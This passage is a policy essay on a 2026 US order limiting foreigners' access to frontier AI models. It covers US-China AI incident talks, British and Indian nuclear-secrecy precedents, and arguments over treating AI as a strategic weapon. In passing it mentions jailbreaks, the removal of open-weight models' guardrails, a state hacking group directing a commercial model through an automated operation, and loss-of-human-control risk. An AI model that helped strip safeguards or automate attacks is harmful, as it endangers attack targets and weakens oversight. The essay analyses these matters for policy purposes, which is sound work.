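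Limits on imports from China would affect the repeated game, because if American companies stopped using Chinese models, a matching Chinese rule would do the United States almost no harm. If China slowed the release of its weights at the same time, American companies would have another reason to stop using them. Each government would then have less to lose from the other's next restriction. AI markets are probably more likely to separate this way than through a sudden exchange of citizens-only rules, because no single step would need to be dramatic.

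The process could also matter less than it seems today. Schaefer imagines that most companies may soon find a model good enough for routine work and keep it for years. A six-month delay in releasing new weights would then hardly affect a firm that processes invoices, and disputes over access would mostly concern cybersecurity and critical infrastructure.

### Europe and other third countries

European governments could hardly match the June order, since few Americans depend on European models. They could retaliate by withholding the machines that print the most advanced chips, which only the Dutch company ASML makes, but that would disrupt the chip supply that Europe also relies on. European politicians talked instead about building their own AI.

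Henna Virkkunen, the EU official in charge of technology sovereignty, called the June order "another wake-up call" for Europe. Aura Salla, a member of the European Parliament who used to work for Meta, said Europe could not keep relying on access that a foreign government could switch off overnight. The order strengthened the case for a European effort that, like China's draft, predated it. According to a commentary from CEPA, a think tank that studies transatlantic policy, European leaders had just announced a plan to rely less on American cloud services, chips and models.

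Other countries are trying the same thing. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, counts about 46 countries putting public money into some 135 sovereign AI projects. The count doesn't measure the projects' size, and many may produce only small models for local languages. Kerry also cites a report he wrote with colleagues at Brookings and the Centre for European Policy Studies, which found that no country, including the United States and China, could develop AI entirely alone. A French model trained on Nvidia chips would protect its users from a US order to Anthropic, but US chip restrictions could still delay its successor.

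In 2013, Edward Snowden's leaks revealed the extent of American electronic surveillance. President Obama reassured Americans that one of the programmes did not apply to US citizens. People elsewhere understood this to mean that it did apply to them, and some began to look for alternatives to American technology. The United States later added safeguards for foreigners, but the EU's highest court still struck down two successive agreements on transferring data across the Atlantic.

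The comparison is useful because foreigners would take the same message from a citizens-only rule, and lifting the rule may not restore their trust. But the comparison has a limit that Kerry does not discuss. American companies still held most of the European cloud market a decade after the leaks, because customers found the alternatives worse or more expensive. Europeans may likewise complain about American AI for years and keep buying it, unless a later cut-off lasts long enough to make them switch suppliers.

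At a G7 summit in France in June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggested giving "trusted partners" privileged access to the newest models. This could give allies a reason not to retaliate. But CEPA warns that Washington could grant or withdraw this access at will, leaving allies to compete for it. Even a country that had access would still have a reason to build its own models in case it later lost that access.

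For many countries without strong models of their own, the practical response is to use whichever good model remains available, which benefits Chinese developers if theirs are the ones that stay available. Unlike a matching rule, keeping Chinese models available puts pressure on the United States without hurting China, so China doesn't have to threaten it in advance.

### Talks on AI incidents

During Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which differ mainly in vocabulary. The American text uses "Super Intelligence", the name Trump prefers, where the Chinese text uses "AI". According to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting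 channel*, officials had met in New York beforehand to discuss sharing information on risks and giving each other early warning of threats.

On 10 November, Bessent said the channel was meant for rapid warnings about serious incidents, and that the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and keep humans in charge of them, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). After the Shenzhen meeting, he said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

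A channel like this could prevent the kind of misunderstanding that the repeated game leaves out. Suppose researchers found another jailbreak and Washington ordered a model offline. An American official could tell Beijing the same day that the order responded to a security flaw and was probably temporary. Chinese officials could then check their own models for the flaw instead of preparing a countermeasure.

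Each side would also have reasons to keep quiet. Warning a rival about a flaw the developer had not yet fixed would show the rival's intelligence service where to look, and the rival might not believe an explanation that suited the caller. Governments also sometimes ignore hotlines. In February 2023, China declined a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

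The talks do not seem to cover the restrictions themselves. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved. At the same summit, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for coordination on safety, according to *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026). The two governments could still agree on narrower matters, such as giving notice before cutting off foreign users, without accepting a global regulator.

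The American side has at least one advantage if it wants to link the November chip rule to the AI dialogue. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Bessent, who runs the Treasury, has also been explaining the dialogue to the public, so he is in a position to trade a change in the rule for progress in the dialogue. Linking the two could make Chinese officials more willing to talk, or it could lead them to treat a safety warning as a bargaining move.

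The channel connects only two governments, so if the US government ordered another sudden shutdown, officials in Delhi and Brussels might still learn about it from the news, as Indian and European companies did in June.

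## Nuclear secrecy as a precedent: Britain and India

The United States has withheld important technology from Britain and India before, and neither responded with a matching rule that did Americans much harm. In 1946 Congress barred the government from sharing atomic information with Britain, which had helped to build the first bombs. India lost most of its foreign nuclear suppliers after it exploded a nuclear device in 1974, and in the 1980s the United States refused to sell it a powerful supercomputer. Both countries built their own nuclear technology and later negotiated access to foreign nuclear technology, Britain after 12 years and India after 34.

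### What the United States promised Britain

Britain was ahead of the United States at first. Brown, in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*, calls it the first state to decide to acquire an atomic bomb, in September 1941, and says it was then unenthusiastic about President Roosevelt's proposal of a joint project. A year later the American effort had grown into the Manhattan Project, while Britain lacked the steel and skilled workers for even a pilot plant. The Nuclear Museum quotes Michael Perrin, an official in the British project, warning that the Americans would soon "see no reason for our butting in".

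Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed in August 1943 to pool their countries' work on the bomb. Their *Quebec Agreement* (1943) promised "full and effective interchange" between scientists working on the same problems. But it left the sharing of information about large plants to be arranged case by case, and it let the president set the terms on which Britain could benefit commercially after the war. British scientists helped design the bomb at Los Alamos, but the Americans kept them out of the plutonium factories.

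In September 1944 the two leaders also agreed that "full collaboration" would continue after Japan's defeat unless both governments agreed to end it. Roosevelt told no one in his government. After he died, officials could not find the American copy, which someone had apparently filed with papers on naval guns because the project's code name was "Tube Alloys".

British politicians later felt betrayed, but historians disagree about how close the wartime partnership had been. Skinner (2019) argues in *The Development of Nuclear Military Strategy and Anglo-American Relations* that the British and American governments had no special atomic partnership during the war and cooperated only on science and resources.

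### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

In November 1945 President Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada signed a short statement calling for "full and effective cooperation" on atomic energy. They soon disagreed about what it meant. In a State Department memorandum, *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, Arneson records that Britain's prime minister, Clement Attlee, asked for help with the plants Britain intended to build. Truman replied that the statement covered only basic science, and that nobody had told him it might oblige the United States to supply designs for a plutonium reactor.

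The US Congress settled the argument in August 1946 with the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. The Act created a category called "restricted data", which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, or using that material to generate power. Such data was secret unless a new Atomic Energy Commission decided it was safe to publish. The Act also banned exchanging information with other nations about industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that enforceable international safeguards existed.

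The Act allowed the death penalty only if the offender intended to injure the United States and the jury recommended it. An American who passed restricted data to Britain just to help an ally faced up to 20 years in prison.

The Act made no exception for wartime partners. British scientists still working in the United States lost access to papers they had written days earlier, much as the June 2026 order barred foreign engineers from models they had helped to build. The Act was also stricter than a citizens-only rule, because it required the FBI to investigate the "character, associations, and loyalty" of people who would handle restricted data, including Americans.

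Espionage helped make the law stricter. According to Brown, the original bill provided for some international exchange of scientific information. In February 1946, while Congress was considering the bill, the public learned of a Soviet spy ring in Canada that included Alan Nunn May, a British physicist. The title of the bill's section on information changed from "Dissemination" to "Control".

### Whether exclusion caused the British bomb

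The British programme was older than the Act, although a small group of ministers approved work on atomic weapons a week after the Act took effect on 1 January 1947. In December 1945, eight months before Congress passed the law, ministers had authorised a reactor at Windscale to produce plutonium, according to a British Academy chronology. *What's the Context?* (2022), by the British government's historians, reports that Churchill told Parliament in November 1945, unchallenged, that he took it as already agreed that Britain should make atomic bombs.

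Some of the causation may have run the other way, since Arneson lists Britain's decision to start its own production among the reasons Britain and the United States had to rethink their wartime arrangements. American negotiators doubted whether they should help build plutonium reactors in a country so exposed to attack.

Exclusion still influenced the decision. NATO did not yet exist, and Attlee feared that the United States might withdraw from Europe again. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, said Britain could not accept "an American monopoly". His more famous remark, that Britain needed a bomb with "the bloody Union Jack on top of it", is weaker evidence because it comes from Perrin's recollection on television in 1982. Brown places it at the January 1947 meeting, but the British Academy dates it to October 1946, when two economic ministers were objecting to the cost of a £30–40 million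 uranium enrichment plant.

The Act also shut out Canada, which had been part of the wartime project and had uranium and a reactor laboratory, but Canada never built a bomb. Britain kept going even when it might have got access. In 1949 the Americans offered to make some of their bombs available if Britain cut back its programme, and the British replied that a first-class power could not depend on others for such a weapon. Britain would therefore probably have built a bomb even without the Act, though the Act made the work harder and removed the best argument for waiting.

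It is harder to say how long the Act delayed the British bomb. British scientists who returned from Los Alamos knew a lot about designing a bomb but had little experience of the plants that made plutonium. The first Windscale reactor started in October 1950, and Britain tested its bomb on 3 October 1952, six years after Congress passed the Act. American plant designs would presumably have saved some of that time. When the two countries resumed sharing in 1958, the British weapons scientist John Corner estimated that his side gained two years' worth of knowledge. His estimate was about later, more advanced weapons, so it is only a rough guide to the earlier delay.

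The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, three years before Britain. One of its sources was Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at Los Alamos. American secrecy therefore held back an ally but failed to keep the bomb from the country Americans feared most. A defender of the Act could fairly reply that Fuchs had collected his material before 1946, while the Americans were still admitting British scientists.

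### Uranium as a bargaining tool

Britain had a stake in the uranium ore that the Americans badly needed. The best ore came from the Belgian Congo, where British investors owned 30% of the company that mined it, and a joint agency bought the ore for both countries.

In *Nuclear Rivals*, a review of a history by Septimus Paul, Greenberg (2001) says that Britain threatened in 1946 to end the agency, and that the United States "capitulated" by agreeing to split the ore equally. Arneson mentions no threat and describes the split as an interim arrangement. Both say that, as a result, Britain accumulated uranium while the American programme ran short.

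In January 1948 the United States agreed to share information with Britain in nine areas, as far as the 1946 Act allowed, in return for most of the new ore and part of the British stockpile. The American official who named the deal a "modus vivendi" said the term usually described adversaries forced by circumstances to get along.

This was the most effective pressure that either Britain or India put on the United States. Britain withheld a raw material, as China did with rare earths in 2025. But it gave up much of its bargaining power for only limited information. Its later requests for full cooperation failed, and Fuchs's exposure in February 1950 ended what little chance they had.

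### How Britain regained access

Congress allowed slightly more sharing in *Public Law 235* (1951) and again in 1954. The larger change followed the Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. Within a week, Britain's prime minister, Harold Macmillan, urged President Eisenhower to pool the two countries' efforts. The two governments signed a cooperation agreement on 3 July 1958, and it took effect a month later (UK Parliament, *Co-operation on the Uses of Atomic Energy for Mutual Defence Purposes*, 1958).

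Congress had amended the Act the day before the signing. Under the amendment, which is still in force, the United States may exchange data on atomic weapons only with a nation that "has made substantial progress" in developing them. Only Britain qualified. The rule gave other allies a reason to start programmes of their own, because they could receive American weapons data only after making substantial progress without it.

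Historians disagree about what persuaded Washington. Greenberg credits a successful British hydrogen bomb test in May 1957. But according to *Britain's Thermonuclear Bluff*, in the London Review of Books, none of the four devices Britain tested that year was a hydrogen bomb in the modern sense, and the tests were partly meant to impress the Americans. Later histories accept that the first tests fell short but count the one in November as a success. Brown gives more weight to Sputnik and Macmillan's diplomacy. The timing supports Brown, since by 1957 Britain had had atomic bombs for five years and had received little in return.

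After the new agreement, a British hydrogen bomb with a warhead based on an American design cost about £500,000. The all-British version before it had cost £1.2 million, which gives some idea of what isolation had cost. However, Britain soon came to depend on the United States for its nuclear weapons, a dependence its officials had refused to accept in 1949.

### India's objection to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

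The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, recognises a country as a nuclear-weapon state only if it had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries had done so: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept international inspections. The five promise to share peaceful nuclear technology and to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

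China qualified because it had tested its first bomb in October 1964, two years after defeating India in a border war. India did not qualify, and it never signed the treaty. Indian governments called it discriminatory because it placed firm duties on countries without nuclear weapons and only a vague one on countries that had them. In 1998 Jaswant Singh, who became foreign minister that year, published an article in *Foreign Affairs* titled "Against Nuclear Apartheid".

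Nothing India did after 1966 could make it a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty, just as good conduct does not help a foreigner meet a citizenship requirement. But a later or movable cutoff date would have rewarded countries for testing, as the American amendment of 1958 arguably did. India could also have joined as a non-weapon state, as most countries did.

### The 1974 test and the suppliers' response

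India received a great deal of foreign nuclear help before 1974. The United States trained more than a thousand Indian scientists under its Atoms for Peace programme. Canada supplied a research reactor, the United States provided heavy water for it, and India promised to use the reactor for peaceful purposes. On 18 May 1974 India exploded a device containing plutonium from that reactor and called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion.

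Most of the denial came after this test and so cannot have caused it. George Perkovich, in *India's Nuclear Bomb* (1999), emphasises domestic politics, national prestige and the influence of a few scientists. Sumit Ganguly, in *India's Pathway to Pokhran II* (1999), gives more weight to threats from China and Pakistan. The two explanations are compatible, since scientists who wanted a test could point to a real danger.

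Canada stopped its nuclear cooperation with India. In 1975 seven supplier countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London to agree on common export rules, and the group became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group. From 1992 its members generally refused to sell reactors or fuel to any country, other than the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, that did not open all its nuclear plants to inspection. India would not open all of its plants because some served its weapons programme.

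India replaced some of what it lost fairly quickly. Its engineers finished a half-built Canadian power reactor in Rajasthan in 1981, and by 1984 they had started up one they built themselves near Madras. A large research reactor that could make plutonium for weapons followed in 1985. When American law cut off the enriched uranium for a power station at Tarapur, France took over the supply, then China, then Russia.

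India could not replace ordinary uranium so easily, because its own ore was scarce and poor. It had planned for 10,000 megawatts of nuclear power by 2000, but in 2008 it had only about 4,100, which supplied roughly 3% of its electricity. Many reactors were running at about half their capacity for lack of fuel. Poor planning and tight budgets contributed to the shortfall along with the restrictions. The restrictions did more damage to India's electricity supply than to its weapons programme, although it was the weapons that had alarmed the suppliers.

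### The 1998 tests and the 2008 waiver

India tested five more devices in May 1998 and declared itself a nuclear-weapon state. Pakistan carried out its own tests two weeks later. The United States cut some aid and credit to India, opposed many international loans, and restricted exports to a long list of Indian laboratories and companies. India's economy still grew by about 6% the next year. President George W. Bush lifted most of the sanctions in September 2001, when the United States wanted partners in the region after the 11 September attacks.

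Nuclear trade took longer to resume. In July 2005 Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced a plan to restore it. India agreed to separate its civilian plants from its military ones, to place 14 of its 22 power reactors under inspection, and to continue its voluntary pause in testing. It did not have to give up its weapons or sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its export rules on 6 September 2008.

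Critics said the waiver rewarded India for staying outside the treaty and weakened the case for belonging to it. Supporters replied that inspectors would see more Indian reactors than before, and that refusing nuclear trade had not made India disarm. The Bush administration also wanted India as a counterweight to China.

With imported uranium, Indian reactors were running at around 80% of capacity within about five years. American companies gained much less. More than a decade after the waiver, none had built a new reactor in India, partly because of an Indian law on liability for accidents.

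### The refused supercomputer and PARAM

In the mid-1980s India asked to buy a Cray X-MP, one of the fastest computers in the world, for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore. American officials feared it might help India design nuclear weapons or missiles. After long negotiations, they blocked that sale but allowed a less powerful Cray for weather forecasting in New Delhi and restricted its use. India therefore had some access, much as foreigners kept access to Anthropic's older models in June 2026.

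In 1988 the Indian government set up the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing, led by the engineer Vijay Bhatkar, with about ₹300 million to build a supercomputer in three years. The centre could not make a processor as fast as Cray's. Instead it linked many cheap processors that worked on parts of a problem at the same time. It unveiled the result, PARAM 8000, in 1991. The largest version had 256 processors, each capable of about 4 million calculations per second, so its peak speed was

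256 × 4 million ≈ 1 billion calculations per second.

PARAM's theoretical peak speed was comparable to that of the machine India had been refused, but programmers had to divide each problem among the processors, and few programs came close to that speed. American machines had also improved by then. Still, the centre had met its target on a small budget, and it sold some PARAM machines abroad.

The American refusal clearly helped Bhatkar's project get money and political support, and Indian accounts usually present PARAM as a triumph over it. But the National Aerospace Laboratories in Bangalore had already built a parallel computer in 1986, so some of this work would have happened anyway. PARAM also depended on processors from the British company Inmos. India got around the ban on buying a finished supercomputer because it could still buy the components for a different kind.

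During the 1990s the United States repeatedly raised the speed at which a computer needed an export licence. PARAM may have strengthened the argument for doing so, but the main reason was that ordinary chips were becoming too fast for the old limits to work.

### What the cases suggest about restricting AI

Matching the American restrictions would have achieved little for Britain or India. Britain kept its own atomic work secret, and a 1948 Indian law did the same for Indian research, but American scientists did not depend on either country's work. Britain's uranium gave it more leverage. India had nothing comparable to withhold, and it waited until the United States had its own reasons to restore trade.

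Restrictions on materials stayed effective longer than restrictions on knowledge. British and Indian scientists could work out for themselves much of what others would not tell them, but they still had to obtain uranium ore. For an AI developer, the closest equivalent to lacking ore is probably a shortage of advanced chips, though how far AI resembles nuclear technology is a separate question.

The United States relented when a rival made the excluded country more useful to it. This happened with Britain after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, and with India as China grew more powerful. By then both countries had shown that they could manage without American help, so there was less reason to keep refusing it. A government shut out of American AI might decide to build a strong model first and negotiate afterwards. That would be risky for a country with less money and fewer scientists than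 Britain or India had.

Britain and India are also unusual because they succeeded in building nuclear weapons. Sweden gave up its work on them around the time it signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and South Korea and Taiwan abandoned their programs under American pressure. The two successes show that a determined state can develop a technology despite a ban, but not how often bans fail.

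## Whether AI should be controlled as a strategic weapon

Nuclear secrecy slowed Britain and India without stopping either of them. The governments that practised it thought the bomb was so powerful that even a delay was worth a great deal, and some people now think the same about frontier AI. Their argument has three steps:

1. Frontier models give the state that has them decisive military or cyber power, or soon will.
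2. A state should deny such power to its rivals.
3. It should therefore control access to frontier models as it controls access to nuclear technology.

Someone could accept all three steps without supporting a citizens-only rule, which also assumes that a person's citizenship is a good guide to the risk of letting them use a model. Nuclear controls apply mostly to materials, equipment and secret data, and even American citizens need a clearance to see a bomb design.

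### Whether citizenship is a good guide to risk

Suppose a provider has 4 million citizen users and 6 million foreign users, and that 20 of the citizens and 60 of the foreigners would use its model for a serious attack. With these invented numbers, a foreigner is twice as likely to be dangerous as a citizen (1 in 100,000 against 1 in 200,000), so citizenship is somewhat predictive of risk. A perfectly enforced citizens-only rule would exclude 60 of the 80 attackers, along with 5,999,940 harmless people.

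Stopping three-quarters of the attackers would be a real gain, though an expensive one, if each could do only limited damage. But if a single attacker could cause a catastrophe, the remaining 20 would be far too many. A more dangerous model therefore strengthens the case for restricting access but weakens the case for using citizenship to decide who gets it.

The premise looks stronger when applied to rival states, but there it matters which state gains from a person's use of the model, and employer and location are better guides to that than citizenship. An Indian engineer in California who writes software for an American bank adds to American power, while an American who works for a Chinese company in Shanghai adds to China's.

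Abiri and Kochenov add that rival models catch up so quickly that a capability will spread whatever documents a provider checks. They accept that the danger is real, and would rely on stronger safeguards, monitoring, and vetted access for dangerous uses. A defender of the citizenship test could reply that it is crude but fast, and that officials in an emergency may have legal power only over foreigners' access. That argument might excuse a rule that lasts 18 days, but it is a poor reason for a permanent one.

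### What Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would restrict

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares AI with nuclear, chemical and biological technologies, which have civilian uses and can also cause mass destruction. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt was chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They think superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, could give one state a "strategic monopoly" on power. For example, such an AI might locate a rival's nuclear submarines and mobile missile launchers, so the rival could no longer count on being able to retaliate.

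*Superintelligence Strategy* expects that China would sabotage an American project that came close to a monopoly on capable AI, by hacking its data centres or, as a last resort, bombing them, and that the United States would do the same to China. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It therefore does not recommend that the United States try to be the only country with capable AI. Its argument assumes that each government can tell how close the other is to a monopoly, which may be difficult when companies keep their strongest models to themselves.

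They propose denying access only to terrorists and small pariah states, and none of their proposed controls depends on citizenship. Governments would track advanced chips "like we treat enriched uranium", companies would protect their models' weights, and providers would verify customers who want models with dangerous capabilities, such as virologists who study pathogens.

They come close to rejecting a nationality rule for foreign staff outright. They say that Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of the researchers at most American AI companies, and that removing them all at once would send this talent abroad. They do worry that officials in a hostile country could pressure a visiting researcher to reveal secrets, and they want companies to be free to vet applicants more rigorously than anti-discrimination laws now allow. Such vetting might often lead companies to reject Chinese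 applicants, but it would still assess each person individually.

Their theory of deterrence also counts against a citizens-only rule. If the United States permanently reserved its best models for Americans, China could see this as the start of a bid for monopoly, even if Washington only wanted to keep a hacking tool away from criminals.

### What Amodei would restrict

Dario Amodei, whose company received the June order, has often compared AI to nuclear weapons himself. In January 2026 he said that selling advanced chips to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). In an essay that month, which Quartz quotes, he suggested that a serious briefing might call powerful AI the worst national security threat in a century. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*,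 he wrote that future strategy must form around AI as it did around nuclear weapons, "but potentially even more so".

The rules he proposes in that essay are much milder than the comparison suggests. For now, he would regulate AI the way the United States regulates aircraft. Outside experts would test the most powerful models for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that failed, for Americans as well as everyone else. He thinks tougher rules may become necessary if models start to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials", but he doesn't want to write them yet.

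Amodei wants a coalition of democracies that would share chips and chipmaking equipment with each other and deny them to adversaries. Other countries could join if they met the coalition's standards. This scheme would include British companies, which the June order shut out.

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025, Amodei made the case for chip controls. He expected that AI smarter than almost everyone at almost everything would require millions of chips. He argued that China might smuggle in tens of thousands but could hardly hide purchases worth $100 billion. If the controls held, he thought, the United States and its allies would lead for a time, and could perhaps extend that lead by using AI to build better AI. The next month, he told ChinaTalk that if the United States and China stayed evenly matched, it would make sense for both to keep advancing.

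Amodei also wrote that the goal was to prevent military dominance, and that everyone, including people in China, should be able to benefit from AI in science and medicine. In practice, it is hard to restrict military use without also restricting those benefits. A Shanghai medical laboratory that could not get chips might turn to an American model over the internet, but Anthropic does not sell there. The company also has a commercial interest in slowing its Chinese competitors, which is a reason to examine his argument closely but not to dismiss it.

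### How AI differs from nuclear technology

Research on AI policy often compares AI to nuclear technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use this comparison and argues that it can be useful even where the two technologies differ, because we can learn from why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. The differences matter more than the similarities for a government deciding what to restrict.

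A frontier model needs a very large number of advanced chips, which only a few companies can make, much as a nuclear bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium. Hendrycks and his co-authors cite a correlation of over 95% between the computing power used to train a model and its scores on standard tests. But the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) that AI has no physical bottleneck like uranium, because the main techniques are well known and other states can match the best models within months.

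Each side is right about a different goal. The uranium needed for a bomb does not shrink much from one year to the next, but the computing needed for a given level of AI ability does. Amodei guessed in 2025 that it was falling about fourfold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would, two years from now, take

100,000 ÷ 4² = 6,250 chips.

A country with too few chips to lead the field could therefore build something as dangerous as today's best model fairly soon. Amodei points out that the leading companies would meanwhile use their own savings to train even better models. Chip controls may keep a rival behind the frontier for a long time, but they cannot long prevent it from gaining any particular ability.

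An AI model is easier to copy than a nuclear weapon. Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union secrets of the American bomb, but Soviet engineers still had to produce the plutonium. A spy who stole a model's weights would have the finished product and could copy it at almost no cost, though he would need chips to run it for many users. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) says the key difference between AI and nuclear technology is how fast AI spreads, and warns that treaties may be too slow to control it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature 23 years after the first atomic explosion, while a frontier model may lead for only a few months.

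Most nuclear power stations use uranium enriched to about 5% or less, while bombs use uranium enriched to about 90%, so an inspector can tell the two apart. Nobody can separate AI models this way, because banks, thieves and millions of people who want help with homework and email use the same models. Hatz found that this is why scholars tend to avoid calling the whole competition over AI an arms race.

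Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) argued that accidents with civilian AI are better compared to nuclear power than to nuclear weapons. A badly run power station mostly harms the country that runs it, so countries did not race to build unsafe ones.

**Verification.** Inspectors could count specialised AI chips much as they account for uranium, according to Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). But uranium centrifuges also release particles that inspectors can detect from some distance, and AI has no obvious equivalent. Inspectors might have to examine code or models, which nuclear arms control has never required. Hendrycks and his co-authors are more hopeful. They say that satellites can easily find undeclared data centres, and that an AI system might one day inspect a rival's code and report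 only whether it broke the rules. Both methods would work better on a huge training project than on a finished model running on a few computers.

The American government owned the bomb project and, after 1946, the country's nuclear material. Private companies build frontier AI models with money from investors and income from foreign customers, so a government that wants to restrict the models must persuade or compel the companies. RUSI warned that a company negotiating alone has little power to resist and may value being named a trusted partner more than staying independent. A policy that began as weapons control could end up favouring cooperative firms.

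### How long a lead in cyber capability lasts

Cyberattacks provide the best current evidence for the first step of the strategic-weapon argument. RUSI cites Anthropic's account of a Chinese state-sponsored group that automated most of an operation against about thirty targets in late 2025. The group used a commercially available model, so it did not need a secret one, and wrote its own software to direct the model through many steps. State hackers evidently find these models useful, but this operation does not show that a model gives decisive power, because governments carried out large hacking campaigns long before they had AI.

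Open-weight models catch up with the best closed models within months. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model at cyber tasks, scored as high as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. That lag is at the upper end of the British institute's earlier estimate. People can also remove an open model's guardrails, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* noted in August 2026.

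The gap in general ability widened slightly between October 2025 and May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). RUSI said the cyber gap had narrowed sharply, but thought closed models were still ahead in the deepest reasoning about how to exploit a flaw.

If an open-weight model takes six or seven months from the June release to match the cyber ability of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it will do so between early December 2026 and early January 2027. A permanent version of the June order would then have kept that level of ability from foreigners for roughly half a year. This estimate is rough because the lag comes from comparisons across several models and Mythos 5 may be unusually strong.

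The military advantage Amodei describes depends on a three-year lead. He compares a country that far behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. The best Chinese models are probably four to nine months behind, so restrictions would have to quadruple even a nine-month lag to produce that gap. A few months could matter much more once AI does most AI research, but the lead would then come from faster research inside the laboratories, and a ban on foreign customers would add little to it.

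Half a year can still be valuable for defence. Suppose a software company gets a strong new model in June and needs four months to find and fix the flaws in its products. It will finish in October, two months before attackers can download a model that finds the same flaws. But a citizens-only rule would deny that head start to foreign defenders, such as a German company whose software runs in American hospitals.

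### The case for resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to abandon nonproliferation, meaning attempts to limit how many people and countries can get powerful AI. They argue that enforcement would become harsher as training became cheaper, and that a few protected companies would control the technology. A country that relied on nonproliferation would also be badly exposed if somebody stole a model's weights. They prefer resilience, which means strengthening the likely targets of attacks. For instance, a government could pay for security testing at hospitals and power grids and reward people who report software flaws.

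In their 2026 essay, they call a government measure extraordinary to the extent that it restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens people who are not responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal process of government. The June order fits all three descriptions fairly well. They consider chip controls modest by comparison and accept that restricting access to advanced models might help briefly, so their disagreement with Hendrycks and his co-authors is narrower than it first appears.

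They also compare AI to encryption software, whose export the United States restricted in the 1990s. The government opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some, and protesters printed the source code of an encryption method on T-shirts. Courts and the executive branch eventually removed most of the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Open-weight models resemble encryption software more than uranium, because anyone can copy them. But a programmer could write encryption software on an ordinary computer, whereas training a frontier model takes a huge data centre, so a government has more chance of controlling AI before its release.

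*AI as Normal Technology* expressly leaves out military AI. Even if it shows that denying access to AI is a poor way to prevent ordinary crime, it does not settle whether a state should keep its best military systems from a rival.

The main dispute is whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that automated tools have long been better than people at finding software flaws, and that defenders benefited even though anyone could download the tools. Hendrycks and his co-authors think that attackers have a strong advantage against critical infrastructure and in bioterrorism. Amodei also expects the attacker's advantage to make biological attacks harder to manage than cyberattacks. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that an attacker would still need materials, equipment and practical skill, and that governments could intervene at those points, for example by screening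 orders for synthetic DNA.

Whether AI should be controlled as a strategic weapon may well depend on the field. A company can send a software fix to millions of computers in a day, but nobody can distribute a new vaccine that fast. The case for withholding a model is therefore stronger when the danger is a pathogen than when it is a flaw in a web browser.

Another reply, the essay *AI Is Not Normal Technology* on the forum LessWrong, objects that AI's early effects could be gradual even if AI is not an ordinary technology. But it agrees that Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may be correct, because holding back AI could weaken a country's defences while its adversaries improved their attacks.

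Resilience also has a practical weakness, which Kapoor and Narayanan admit. It is much harder than sending one letter from the Commerce Department, because it requires Congress, several agencies and thousands of hospitals and utilities to do their jobs well, and the federal government has a poor record of organising such work.

### The cost to American exports

The Trump administration's own AI strategy called for the world to adopt American models, chips and standards, and the government set up a programme to promote their export as a package. Kerry, a former acting commerce secretary, argues that the June order undermined this strategy and treated allies as adversaries. Even before the order, he had heard foreign diplomats complain that Anthropic at first admitted only American organisations to Project Glasswing. Countries can also turn to other suppliers. Singapore's national AI programme,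 for example, builds on Alibaba's Qwen models, according to RUSI.

If frontier models were like nuclear weapons, lost sales would hardly matter, just as they hardly matter for warheads. A government that took this comparison seriously would restrict chips more tightly than models, and China more tightly than its own allies. American policy in 2026 did not do this consistently. In January, according to Bloomberg, the government was moving to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China. In June, it barred British and Canadian citizens from two models.

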